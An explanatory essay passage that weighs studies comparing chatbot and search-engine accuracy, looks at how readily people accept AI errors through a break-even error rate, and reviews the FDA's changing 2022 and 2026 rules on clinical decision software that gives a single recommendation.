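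Without a baseline, it can be hard to tell whether AI answers are getting better or worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests chatbots with false claims that are circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* reports that the rate ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection AI's Pi. One of the three versions of each question was a deliberate attempt to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

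Over the same year, though, the share of questions that the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. If every answer that didn't repeat the false claim debunked it, the share of answers that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%, so users were getting more corrections as well as more falsehoods.

Whether users were worse off depends on what they used to do when a chatbot wouldn't answer. Answering those questions added 17 false answers per hundred questions. If users had always turned to a search engine instead, it also saved them 31 searches. Counting only falsehoods, they were then worse off unless more than 55% of those searches (17 ÷ 31) would have misled them. NewsGuard's audit did not measure how often that would have happened.

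### NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test

In August 2026, the American public radio network NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a test that did include search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. For example, Russia had shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

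*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that put the same 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex). The test produced 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries from the tops of those pages.

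The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". Ten Western chatbots had a similar result in a separate NewsGuard audit that month, failing to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to respond (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*).

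NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by counting only the cases where a tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%) and search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%). The AI summaries debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. The average for AI summaries is therefore a poor guide for someone who only uses Google.

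If the 300 chatbot answers and search pages were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. But they all come from the same 15 stories. One story on which all four search engines failed both questions would account for eight of their 18 failures, and one on which all six chatbots did the same would account for all of theirs. The test is good evidence that chatbots can match search engines on questions like these, but weaker evidence that they make fewer than half as many errors.

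### What counted as a failure

NPR scored AI answers by asking three things about each:

- whether it began with a direct, accurate answer or, for a leading question, challenged the premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion

An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none was a complete fail, and anything in between was "muddled". If the 12 failures in the comparison were the complete fails, about 33 answers were muddled.

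A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link, anywhere on the page, did not uncritically repeat the false story. A link could count as relevant just by giving background on the people or events involved, so a page could pass even if nothing on it denied the story.

This rule favors search engines. A reader who opens the first link may find the falsehood there and never reach the correction in the eighth, whereas everyone who reads a chatbot's answer sees what NPR graded. The search engines still failed more often, so in this respect NPR probably understated the chatbots' lead.

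However, the rule for chatbots was also generous. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI did mention that it couldn't find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but may not excuse everything above it.

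If muddled answers counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate would be about 25%, compared with 15% for the search engines. But it would be unfair to tighten the rule only for chatbots. A matching rule for search engines might fail any results page whose first relevant link repeated the falsehood, and that would raise their failure rate too, perhaps by a lot.

This scoring was hardest on the AI summaries. NPR judged each summary by its own text, although anyone who reads one also has the ordinary results underneath. A good link could count in favor of the search results but not the summary above them. Google's spokesman reasonably complained that many of the "failed" responses had provided useful context and links, but how much those links help depends on how many people look past the summary. The finding that summaries did worse than links is therefore less secure than the finding that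 chatbots did better.

### Google's complaint about rare questions

Google also objected that the questions were "rare" and not representative of how people normally use its products. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise that audit for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. In their own test of 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's, only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in reply to very specific questions that matched stories found on those sites but little covered elsewhere. They call such gaps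 in coverage "data voids", where a chatbot searching the web finds little except the propaganda.

So Google is right that the failure rates in NPR's test are a poor guide to how the tools handle ordinary questions. But all the tools got the same questions, and a data void is as much a problem for a search engine as for a chatbot that relies on one. Rare questions would make the comparison unfair only if they favored one side. They may have favored the chatbots, because a chatbot can tell the user that Ukraine didn't bomb the monastery, whereas a search engine has to find an article that does. The search engine wouldn't have this disadvantage with an ordinary question, such as how long cooked rice keeps.

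The choice of stories may also have helped. Abu-Fadel describes research by Wack and others in which AI models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that none had addressed. NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 stories. If those were online, both chatbots and search engines may do worse with a falsehood only a few hours old, which may not have been fact-checked yet.

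Rare questions can still matter to the people who ask them. The people most likely to ask about Ukrainian soldiers in France have just watched the fake *Le Point* video and already half believe the story.

### Health questions, search engines and older models

The most widely quoted comparison is about health. In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025) asked four search engines and seven language models 150 yes/no questions, such as whether a treatment works for a particular illness. The search engines answered 50–70% correctly and the models about 80%.

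Search engines scored lower mostly because web pages that didn't answer the question counted as failures, just as pages with bad advice did. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues left out the pages with no answer, 80–90% of the rest were correct, about as good as the models. A person who opens a page without an answer loses half a minute and tries the next one, so the 50–70% figure exaggerates the harm.

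To allow for this, they simulated the "lazy" and "diligent" readers that Liu and colleagues later used in their study of Chinese searches. The lazy reader looked at two results or fewer, on average, before finding a yes or a no. The diligent reader took the majority of three answers, which meant looking at four to six results, and did no better. Some readers reached the end of the results without enough answers to decide. The models generally did better than either reader, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

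Even that smaller lead may be partly an artefact, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was used to extract a yes or no answer from each web page. Suppose the pages were right 90% of the time and GPT-3 misread one in ten, taking yes for no or the reverse. The search engines' measured accuracy would then be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), eight points too low. The models being tested answered yes or no directly, so their answers didn't need this step.

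The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On the newest 50 questions, ChatGPT was right 76% of the time when given only the question and 90% when the prompt also guided it towards expert sources. Most people just type the question, so 76% is the figure to compare with search. GPT-4 did well on those questions but was right only 68% of the time on an older set, even with the expert prompt.

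Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also gave five of the models passages from Google's results along with each question, which is roughly how an AI Overview works. The weakest model improved most, from 36% to over 70% on one set of questions. But on questions about COVID-19, where the models were already doing well, four of the five got worse. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

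The content of the passages mattered more than whether the models had any. The models hardly ever failed when all three passages were correct, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong. A model that relies on search results therefore repeats some of their errors, so an AI answer is likely to be wrong when the links beneath it are wrong.

Search engines and AI systems can also be wrong on the same questions when the model hasn't seen the search results. All the models got the same few questions wrong. On the COVID-19 set, an average of 53% of the top ten results from Google and the other engines were correct, but only 6% were correct for the questions that all the models got wrong. Checking a chatbot with a search, or a search with a chatbot, is therefore least useful on the questions where people need the check most.

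### A rule for reading a page of links

These tests differed in what they counted as the search engine's answer. *Clinical Accuracy of Large Language Models and Google Search Responses* used questions about postpartum depression, asked in 2023, and graded only what Google displayed first, without opening any links.

The rule for scoring search results can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose someone in Britain, where the NHS advises keeping cooked rice for no more than one day, searches for how long it keeps. The first link is a recipe that doesn't mention storage, the second says a week, the third and fourth say one day, and the rest are recipes.

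| Rule | What the reader takes from the page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First thing displayed | Nothing about storage | No answer |
| Lazy reader | A week | Wrong |
| Diligent reader | One day, by two to one | Right |
| NPR's rule | At least one good link is available | Pass |

A chatbot that answered "two days" would score better than this page under one rule and worse under another. NPR's rule measures whether a reader could have found the truth. That makes sense for judging a search engine, but a comparative standard for AI answers should measure what people would have come away believing. The lazy reader is probably a closer measure of that, and researchers could report results under several rules, as Fernández-Pichel and colleagues did with two.

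Testers also need to choose questions without regard to which tool can answer them, which the Tow Center didn't do, and to treat missing answers the same way for both tools. If a page without an answer counts against a search engine, a refusal should count against a chatbot.

Tests also need to use current models. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and earlier, but *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, published in September 2026, still cites their figures of 80% and 50–70% as evidence that chatbots are more accurate than search engines. In a more recent test, Liu and colleagues found the two about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the links, so researchers have to remove it if they want to know what people would have read without AI.

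Even the best of these rules is a guess about how people behave. Real people skip links, misread pages and bring their own beliefs to the search. Some researchers have therefore given one group a chatbot and another a search engine, then recorded what each group got right.

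## Experiments comparing AI answers with ordinary search

The break-even formula depends on whether people accept errors more readily from a direct answer than from a page of links. Some researchers have asked people how much they trust what they read. Others have recorded what people do with it, which is what matters for the formula. The results don't always agree, because people may say they are slightly warier of AI and still copy down its mistakes.

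### Choosing a delivery car

In the spring of 2023, four researchers at Microsoft asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city. For each of five pairs of sport utility vehicles, participants had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length, since a delivery car should hold a lot and be easy to park. They couldn't rely on memory, so they had to look up the measurements. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a search engine that returned links or a tool that answered in sentences using GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots. They released the results in 2023 as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The final version is *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025).

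People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine, and enjoyed the experience much more. On the first four pairs, which the tool handled well, the AI users chose correctly 95.3% of the time and the search users 92.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the tool often gave that car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the instructions said to measure with the seats down. This made the roomiest car appear to be the smallest. Among search users, 93% still chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI users.

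The logs show why. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it and chose the wrong car. None of them questioned the figure, though it was oddly small for such a big vehicle. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right car. Many of them had rephrased the question or split it into several simpler ones, whereas most of those who made a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question as given.

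So error acceptance was 100% in this experiment, though with only 27 people the true rate could be as low as about 87%. The AI users rated their results as no less reliable than the search users rated theirs, which suggests that those who were misled didn't know it.

Some features of the experiment probably raised acceptance. Participants got $4 whether or not they chose well, and some complained that the tool cited no sources. The tool had also just answered four easier questions, mostly correctly. That last feature is realistic, though, because a system that is right nine times in ten will usually have been right several times in a row before it makes a mistake.

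### The break-even rate for the car tool

Spatharioti and colleagues don't report how many search users came across a wrong figure on a web page, so we can't calculate error acceptance for links. Fortunately, the formula doesn't need it separately. It needs only the share of people the source leaves with a wrong answer, which the experiment did measure. On the first four pairs, 7.7% of the search users' choices were wrong. If people accept everything the AI tool tells them, then:

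break-even AI error rate = 7.7% ÷ 100% ≈ 8%

On the 4Runner question, the tool gave 53% of its users a wrong answer. The 8% error rate for search users is a rough estimate because the sample was small, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 17%. Some of their mistakes were probably arithmetic slips rather than false beliefs picked up from a website, but a person who wants to buy the right car would presumably count those too.

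We can also ask how common questions like the 4Runner one would have to be before people were better off with links. Suppose a share *h* of all comparisons were as hard for the tool as that one, and the rest were as easy as the first four. The two groups would do equally well when:

95.3 − 48.3*h* = 92.3 + 0.7*h*

This gives an *h* of about 6%, or one comparison in 16. The result depends on the AI users' three-point lead on the easy pairs. If that lead was luck and the tools are equally good on easy questions, even a small share of hard questions would put the AI tool behind.

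### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool and varied only how it displayed its measurements. They used the older GPT-3 because its output included the probability it assigned to each number. One group saw plain text. A second saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third saw those in red and the rest in green.

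On the last of the three pairs, the tool was again likely to be wrong at first. Only 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red numbers and 58% of those who saw red and green. The colours worked by making people ask again. Among people whose opening query asked for the whole comparison, 2 of the 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of the 31 with colours. On the previous pair, where the tool's first answer was right, the figures were 2 of 19 and 5 of 24, so the colours caused only a little unnecessary checking.

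With the colours, wrong choices fell from 74% to between 42% and 47%. If the tool initially misled the same share of people in each group, the colours cut error acceptance by about two-fifths. In the earlier calculation, that reduction would raise the break-even error rate from about 8% to between 12% and 14%.

This is probably close to the best such a display could do. The researchers had secretly given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. People who asked again therefore got the correct figures, and the red numbers appeared mostly where the tool was wrong. An ordinary chatbot is sometimes confident when wrong, and may repeat its mistake when asked again.

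### The same text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked a far larger group what they thought of AI answers. They recruited 4,927 Americans to match the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and in March and April 2024 showed them the answers Google's AI had given to nine queries. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others asked about policies against inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change.

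Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged all five to get a trust score. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with an interested friend.

The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups. One group read the answers as plain text and knew that AI had written them. A "traditional search" group read the same words laid out like a Google featured snippet, and the researchers told them that AI had not written the text. The other four groups knew that the text came from AI and also saw references, coloured highlighting, a line about how many users had found such information helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

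| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust score | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet layout, described as not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Line about other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The "traditional search" group never saw a list of links, so the top row isn't evidence that people trust search engines more than AI. These participants had no other pages to compare, and nothing that might have contradicted the answer. Because the wording was identical, the experiment does a good job of isolating the effect of being told that AI wrote the answer, apart from the small change in layout. It can't show whether people believe one direct answer more readily than ten links.

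Even the label's effect on trust is doubtful. The difference was only 0.04 on a seven-point scale, and it failed one of Li and Aral's own checks. When they randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times by computer, a difference that large appeared by chance about 27% of the time. The original test probably overstated the evidence because each person gave nine ratings and the analysis didn't group them by person. The label's effect on willingness to share passed the same check, with a difference that large appearing by chance only 2.4% of the time. So people seem slightly less willing to share an answer they think AI wrote, but may trust it just as much.

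The label may help a little when an answer contains mistakes. The researchers noticed mistakes in two of the nine answers. The inflation answer recommended cutting taxes and raising government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and the vaccine answer wrongly limited a booster recommendation to people aged 19 to 26. The label reduced willingness to share both answers, and inflation was the only topic on which it clearly reduced trust. However, it also reduced willingness to share the climate change answer, in which nobody had reported a mistake, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

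### References that nobody opens

References made people trust the answers more. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral prepared a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page, and people trusted it about as much as the original.

Most participants probably never discovered the bad link. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page but made only a third of a click more on average. The bad link was one among several, and the text was the same in both versions, so ignoring the link didn't lead anybody to a new false belief. Worryingly, though, the references increased trust without being read. If a company adds links to an inaccurate answer, readers who don't open them may become more likely to accept its errors, and the links help only those who do.

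Coloured highlighting, by contrast, lowered trust. Li and Aral marked claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and some participants also saw claims with valid references marked in green. The drop was larger when orange was the only colour. Since participants rated each answer as a whole, we don't know whether they became warier of the right sentences.

Colours lowered trust among Li and Aral's participants, who nonetheless spent five seconds less on each page. This is nearly the reverse of the car experiment, where colours changed what people did but had no clear effect on how reliable they thought the tool was. One likely reason is that the car buyers could ask the tool another question, while Li and Aral's participants only had to read and rate.

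Trust barely predicted behaviour in Li and Aral's data, although they say that it does. Each extra point on the trust score was associated with about one second less on a page where people typically spent around 50 seconds, and trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in time spent. Researchers will therefore have to measure directly how often readers act on false answers.

Trust in the answers also varied between groups, and was higher among frequent users of generative AI, people with a college degree and people who worked in technology. References had more influence on people without a degree. If acceptance of errors varies in the same way, an AI system with a single error rate could meet the comparative standard for some users and fail it for others.

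### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did measure behaviour, though against a different baseline. They describe "cognitive surrender", where a person adopts an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the reasoning.

The studies used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the price of the ball, but the answer is five. In the first study, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a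 short explanation each time.

People opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

Two further studies changed the conditions. A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but made no clear difference to how often they followed bad advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). In the last study, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They followed wrong answers 57.7% of the time, compared with 80% for participants who got neither the money nor the feedback. Since the two came together, we can't tell which mattered more, and few people get either when they ask a chatbot an everyday question.

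The name "cognitive surrender" makes this sound worse than it was. In the first study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. With an even mix, that averages about 51%, so people did better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with no assistant. The chatbot would have had to be wrong more often still to do net harm. If *e* is its error rate, the gains and losses balance when:

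25.2 × (1 − *e*) = 14.3 × *e*

The result is an error rate of about 64%, compared with about 8% in the car experiment. People accepted most of the AI's errors in both experiments, so the gap comes mainly from the baseline. A search engine is a good way to look up the length of a car. Most people's unaided guesses at trick questions are poor, so a comparative standard would let a company release a very inaccurate puzzle assistant.

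The chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the advice it offered was wrong. This added confidence is a drawback even for people whose answers improved, because they have less reason to check when they feel sure.

The 80% figure may not apply to ordinary questions. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have given them without help. That could make acceptance higher than it would be for an error that looks strange. But anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, so acceptance could also be lower than it would be for a question like how long rice keeps, which people can't answer by reasoning alone.

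### When people can use both

These experiments gave people an AI system, a search engine or neither, but at home people can use both. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use a chatbot and the web together. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. For each question, a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed an answer with working links, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button next to the answer opened Google's results without the AI summary. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

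People relied on wrong answers even when they could check them. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, depending more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself. Very few followed the chatbot's links, which made up 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. This fits Li and Aral's finding that references reassure people who don't read them.

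More surprisingly, people who consulted other AI systems tended to be more accurate, but people who visited ordinary websites did not. The experiment put web search at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. People who looked it up would often have found pages that seemed to confirm it. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues had found a similar overlap between the errors of models and search engines on health questions. Checking an AI answer against the web works better when websites don't repeat the AI's mistake, as with the 4Runner.

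Half of the participants had a warm chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than people who had a neutral chatbot. A company can therefore partly control how often people accept its chatbot's errors. By the break-even formula, a company that makes its chatbot friendlier would also have to make it more accurate to leave people no worse informed than before.

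Yazan and colleagues may have underestimated how much people rely on chatbots. They removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had not made an effort, but some real users don't make an effort either.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes a small 2023 experiment in which people checking a news story scored 5.83 with ChatGPT and 8.37 with Google. The researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group had relied on it too much. The wording of the question affected whether ChatGPT got the story right. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and others in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI system. The people with AI could also search the web, which helped them, but they still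 did worse overall than the people without AI.

Other studies found no loss of accuracy. NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or theme parks, using mainly ChatGPT or mainly Google. Yazan and colleagues report that in a very similar experiment by Kaiser and others, the ChatGPT users opened fewer websites and chose just as well. These findings don't conflict with the results for cars, because the AI performed well on these questions and checking less does no harm when the answer is right.

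In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's browsing outside the laboratory and found that those who adopted chatbots went on to visit a wider range of sites, often combining chatbots with ordinary search. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that direct answers will end browsing, but it doesn't show that people check the answers they get. Someone can visit many new sites and still accept a chatbot's answer without checking it.

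### Learning less from a correct answer

A direct answer might also leave people worse off even if it contains no errors. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from AI summaries or from web links. People who read the summaries gained shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding sources and fitting them together, which readers of a summary don't have to do.

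Melumad and Yun had 1,501 other people rate the advice participants wrote, without knowing how the writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice from search users, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes as a limitation that participants earned the same whether their advice was good or bad. Someone researching her own illness would probably try harder with either tool.

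Shallow learning is a real drawback of direct answers, but it isn't a good reason to demand greater accuracy, because even a summary with no errors would do the searching for the reader. The remedy is to change how people use the answers, perhaps by showing them sources to compare. If other people are less willing to follow advice that came from an AI summary, there may even be a small benefit for accuracy, since any mistakes in the summary will spread less far, but so will whatever it got right.

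### How large a margin?

The experiments that recorded both the AI's answer and the person's choice allow rough estimates of error acceptance for direct answers.

| Experiment | Task | Wrong AI answers that people adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Comparing cars | 100% (27 of 27 people) |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | Puzzles | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave, second study | Puzzles with a 30-second limit | 72% |
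| Shaw and Nave, third study | Puzzles with payment and feedback | 58% |

The puzzle figures count only the times when people opened the chat. That is the right measure for someone who has asked a chatbot a question, but the figures may be too high for AI Overviews, which appear whether or not anyone wants them.

None of these experiments counted the people who read a false web page and believed it, so there is no matching figure for ranked links. That figure would be well above zero. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online to check a false or misleading article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true.

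Without that figure, we can only calculate the margin under different assumptions. The table gives the AI system's break-even error rate if ranked links mislead 20% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| AI errors accepted | If readers accept 40% of link errors | If they accept 60% | If they accept 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 80% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 58% | 14% | 21% | 28% |

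If 80% is the most typical share of false AI answers that readers believe, AI would need half the error rate of links if readers catch most of the false pages they see, and the same error rate if they believe 80% of those pages. In the bottom row, AI could make more errors than links in two cases out of three, but that row compares AI users who had money at stake with link users who may not have. Payment would probably make people more careful with links too.

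Which column to use probably depends on the question. Readers are most likely to catch a false page when other pages contradict it, as they do for cooked rice. A direct answer hides that disagreement, so the case for a margin is strongest for such questions. If most pages repeat the same mistake, ranked links offer little protection, and an AI system that matches the pages' error rate may do no extra harm.

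An experiment could settle fairly cheaply whether people are more likely to believe a false claim when they read it in an AI answer than when they find it through ordinary search. Researchers would show one group a direct answer containing a false claim and another group a page of links in which one site makes the same claim, then record what share of the people in each group who read the claim came to believe it.

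## Clinical software that gives one recommendation or a list of options

Software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients can list several options, much like a page of links, or give a single recommendation, like a chatbot's answer. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, made this difference part of its test for which software to regulate. It worried that doctors would accept a single recommendation too readily.

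### Pilots and automated aids

The worry predates modern AI. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people use automated aids in the cockpit, and described two kinds of error that automation bias produces. A pilot makes an error of commission if she shuts down a healthy engine because a display wrongly indicates a fire, although her other instruments look normal. She makes an error of omission if the autopilot fails to level off at the right altitude and she doesn't notice because no warning sounded.

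In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events it failed to announce, and sometimes followed its advice when instruments that were always right contradicted it.

Doctors can make the same errors. One might prescribe a drug because the software recommends it, despite an allergy recorded in the patient's notes. Another might miss a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. A list of options could help with the first error by reminding the doctor that there are alternatives. It would do little for the second, because a doctor can overlook a diagnosis missing from the list as easily as a drug combination that triggered no alert.

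### The FDA's 2022 guidance

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Companies can sell that software without FDA review. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, it must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
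3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The argument has mostly been about the third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, since replaced, the FDA decided that software giving one specific diagnosis or treatment was directing the doctor rather than supporting her. A prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could therefore meet the criterion, but software that named one chemotherapy drug could not. Nor could software that calculated a patient's risk of a disease or reported that the patient "may exhibit signs" of it. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 text.

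The FDA reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software offers one answer, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. It thought urgency had a similar effect, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis, therefore failed the third and fourth criteria even if it was accurate.

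Software that failed a criterion fell under the FDA's rules for devices, which can require the company to get clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA set no maximum error rate here. It asked for more scrutiny where it expected doctors to accept more errors, which is consistent with the break-even formula if that expectation was right.

Offering a list of options did not by itself exempt software from regulation as a medical device. In one FDA example, software that ranked depression treatments using a database of clinical studies still counted as a device because doctors couldn't see the full study reports or tell which studies best matched their patient. Software that advised patients instead of professionals was also a device, whatever its format, although the FDA has separate policies that exempt some low-risk products from enforcement.

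### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The four criteria are part of the law and did not change, so software that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Companies can now sell such software without FDA review, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion whenever it thinks it should.

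The guidance illustrates the policy with pairs of similar programs. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA town hall, gives the criterion that each regulated version fails.

| The FDA won't enforce the device rules | The FDA still regulates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time to review the basis |
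| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review the basis |

The FDA also deleted its statement that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer, and its rule that risk scores fail the third criterion. It moved its definition of automation bias and its warning about urgency to the fourth criterion. Since the new policy excuses software only from the third criterion, urgent software remains regulated. In the FDA's town hall transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras adds that a prediction about the next 24 hours doesn't always fail the fourth criterion, because the result depends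 on whether the doctor has time to consider the basis for the prediction.

The FDA now draws some distinctions so fine that a busy oncologist might not notice them. In 2022 it said that software was a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. In 2026 it added an example of software that uses the same information to tell the doctor that her patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. This software is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion.

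Under the new guidance, companies should also give doctors simpler explanations, summarising their general approach and putting the information most relevant to the decision first, so that doctors aren't overloaded. This seems sensible if the aim is to get doctors to check recommendations, because few will read a long technical account between patients. Software built on a large language model can qualify too, according to Deoras, if it gives doctors enough information to review the basis for its recommendations.

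### Why the FDA changed its mind

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects them to the administration's wider emphasis on deregulation. The 2022 guidance had also been unpopular with the industry. According to the National Law Review, the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind it because it differed materially from the draft the public had commented on. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that the law arguably didn't contain.

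These reasons don't include any finding that doctors handle single recommendations well. The 2022 and 2026 versions cite the same 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings in their passages on automation bias. The FDA also didn't ask for public comment before issuing the revision, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

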